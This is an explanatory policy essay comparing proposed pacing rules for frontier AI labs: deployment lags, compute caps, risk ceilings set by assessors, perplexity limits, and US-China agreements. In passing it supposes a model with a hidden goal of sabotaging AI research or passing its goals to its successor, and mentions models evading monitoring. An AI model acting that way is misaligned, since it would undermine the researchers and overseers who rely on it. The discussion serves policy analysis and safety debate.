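Under the AI Futures Project's longer version of this lag, labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the best model makes research about 1.5 times as fast after nine months as it was at the start, and ten times as fast after 18. The lag would therefore reduce a lab's research speed by about a third at month nine and 85 percent at month 18. The real loss would be smaller, because slower progress would narrow the gap between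 the old model and the new one. The lag would still have the most effect late in the speedup, when fixed shares of compute have the least effect.

A speed limit also means that a model with a hidden goal of sabotaging AI research, or of passing its goals on to its successor, would get the chance much later. People who think recursive self-improvement is a fantasy have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to hardly slow anything.

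Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. An engineer who asks the newest model to fix a data-sorting program may be doing ordinary office work or preparing the next training run. Exceptions for testing and safety research would be valuable, but each one would give labs another way to disguise restricted work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when a lab releases the model to the public. His reasoning, as AdamYedidia (2026) summarises it in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, is that if a company doesn't trust a model with customers, it certainly shouldn't trust it to build the next one. This rule would stop labs from racing ahead in private. But it would also reward a lab for releasing a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had good reason to restrict, because a model that behaves well inside the lab can still be dangerous in the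 hands of criminals.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate limits on research compute as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The compute limit slows labs at once, and the lag takes over as models become better researchers.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

A law could try to limit danger directly, since compute and waiting times matter only because they affect it. In the AI Futures Project's last option, several outside assessors with employee-level access estimate the risk that each company will cause an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government averages their estimates and keeps each company's risk below a limit, for example 1 percent a month.

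This limit is far looser than those in other industries. The FAA tolerates at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three AI companies that each stayed at exactly 1 percent for a year would together create a risk of about 30 percent. The project still thinks the limit would be hard to meet if AI research became very fast, and it presents the figure only as an example.

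A risk ceiling rewards companies for anything that makes them safer. A lab could meet it by going slower, withdrawing a model that misbehaved, or choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily. A limit on compute doesn't reward the last two measures.

In the summer, the AI Futures Project called this its best guess at the ideal system, but by November one of its researchers was arguing against a closely related one. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to rules that let a company continue whenever auditors accept its argument that a model is safe. Westover says nobody yet knows how to make such an argument convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies might go on taking the same risks with official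 approval. Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines another difficulty: a government that limits the danger usually also wants to limit the delay, because of foreign rivals. It promises that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

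In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits if nobody had learned anything about safety. Safety knowledge must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since

$$2^{5.8} \approx 57$$

If a lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The climb normally takes 18 months and may take up to 12 more, so the lab has at most 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could satisfy both promises.

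A rule that comes close to this minimum has the lab learn first and build later. The lab spends a period entirely on safety research and then repeats the full-speed climb. Its compute quadruples in a year, so after a 12-month wait it can follow the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half:

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.125$$

The rest can go on improving safety. This plan works if safety research is at least about 21 percent more productive than the bare minimum. At that level, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and higher productivity makes it easier to keep both promises. In the strictest version, customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a 7.5-month learning period is enough and the five-year loss falls to about 4 percent.

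A regulator who can't measure this productivity has to choose between risking a longer delay than promised and risking more danger than promised. Fixed shares of compute make the delay predictable, but the danger may turn out far higher than anyone expected. A ceiling that assessors could measure accurately would limit the danger, but it might delay development for years.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

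Assessors will argue about risk, so some people want to tie a limit to a number that a computer can calculate. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If $p_k$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position $k$, then over $n$ tokens

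$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln p_k$$

Perplexity is $e$ raised to this power, and lower values are better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures log-perplexity, also called loss, on some of its own source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki asking developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring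 AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Pachocki thought the urgency of a shared standard outweighed this drawback, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three faults with loss as a limit. First, loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, after the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below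 o1. Second, a lab can change its loss figure by altering how it trains or tests a model. Third, a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a comic example of how a lab could cheat a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The lab could train a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would catch this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest design choices.

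Comparing labs is also difficult. If two models predict the same text equally well, but one splits each word into twice as many tokens, its loss per token will be half as high. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a single limit on loss per token would treat the two companies differently. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would mostly solve this problem.

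Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because it would slow one important route to stronger models and establish a standard that labs could improve later. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, so that a lab that broke it, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. Kaplan would rather combine measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A set of measures is harder to game than one number, but it leaves more room for dispute about whether a lab has exceeded the limit.

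### Who benefits from the rules

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic had already faced similar suspicion when it called in June for a joint pause, days after filing to sell shares. Scientific American found sceptics who read that call as a business strategy to attract regulation while the company kept racing.

A large lab can afford tests and audits more easily than a small one. The state laws and Amodei's June proposal partly address this by covering only companies above a size or compute threshold. Sacks's charge is much more plausible against some speed limits than others, because they favour different companies. A new lab with no customers could not meet a rule that 70 percent of compute must serve customers, so the rule would protect established companies unless it exempted newcomers. A waiting period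 mostly holds back whoever has the strongest new model, which in late 2026 often meant Anthropic.

Sacks's position is closer to a speed limit than it sounds. Leicht reports that Sacks doubts recursive self-improvement and wants labs to spend more compute on good products and less on a process that might get out of control. A rule reserving a minimum share of compute for customers would require labs to make that shift.

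Companies could also gain too much influence over their assessors, or a government could misuse its powers to hurt a company it dislikes. A risk ceiling is more vulnerable to both than a compute limit, because bias in an assessor's judgement is hard to prove.

OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, not companies, should set the pace of AI. That is a good reason for a law, since people outside the labs share both the danger and the harm from delay. But five months later, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt limits themselves, without naming anyone to judge whether they had kept them. The two positions are consistent if the companies' limits are a temporary measure until a legislature acts, which may take years. Leicht warns that if nobody has prepared a workable method by then, frightened politicians will choose a crude one, such as shutting down one or two labs.

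### Rivals outside the law

An American speed limit wouldn't bind Chinese labs, but the AI Futures Project gives several reasons to impose one anyway. China might adopt similar rules for its own safety. Chinese developers copy American models and methods, so they would have less to copy if the leading American labs slowed down. Labs could use the time to protect their models from theft. And if American development halted, China would probably need about a year to catch up, so the US government could lift the limit if a Chinese lab came too close.

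In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that a risk ceiling or a lag on research models makes the American labs safer but can raise the risk for the world if the follower keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader most at high levels of capability. This late slowdown makes a lag attractive at home, but it also gives a close, less careful follower time to catch up at those levels with less safety knowledge. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay more evenly.

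A domestic law can gain only about as much time as the country's lead over other countries allows. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an international agreement, and objects that Amodei writes as if a slowdown in one country might be enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate.

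The United States and China took a small step in September 2026, when the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents during a Chinese state visit. Amodei welcomed it. The hotline could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit the speed of AI development or give either side a way to check what the other is doing.

Checking compliance would get harder during a long pause. Both countries would keep adding chips, so a secret project could make the same progress in less time each year. In Gan's example, a follower would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped if it started at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months if it started two years later. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter it. After about 19 months, deterrence would cost more than the agreement was worth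 to one of the two sides. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

These dates depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain, but they are far earlier than the end of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring, a limit on compute growth, or safety research so valuable to both countries that neither wanted to end the pause.
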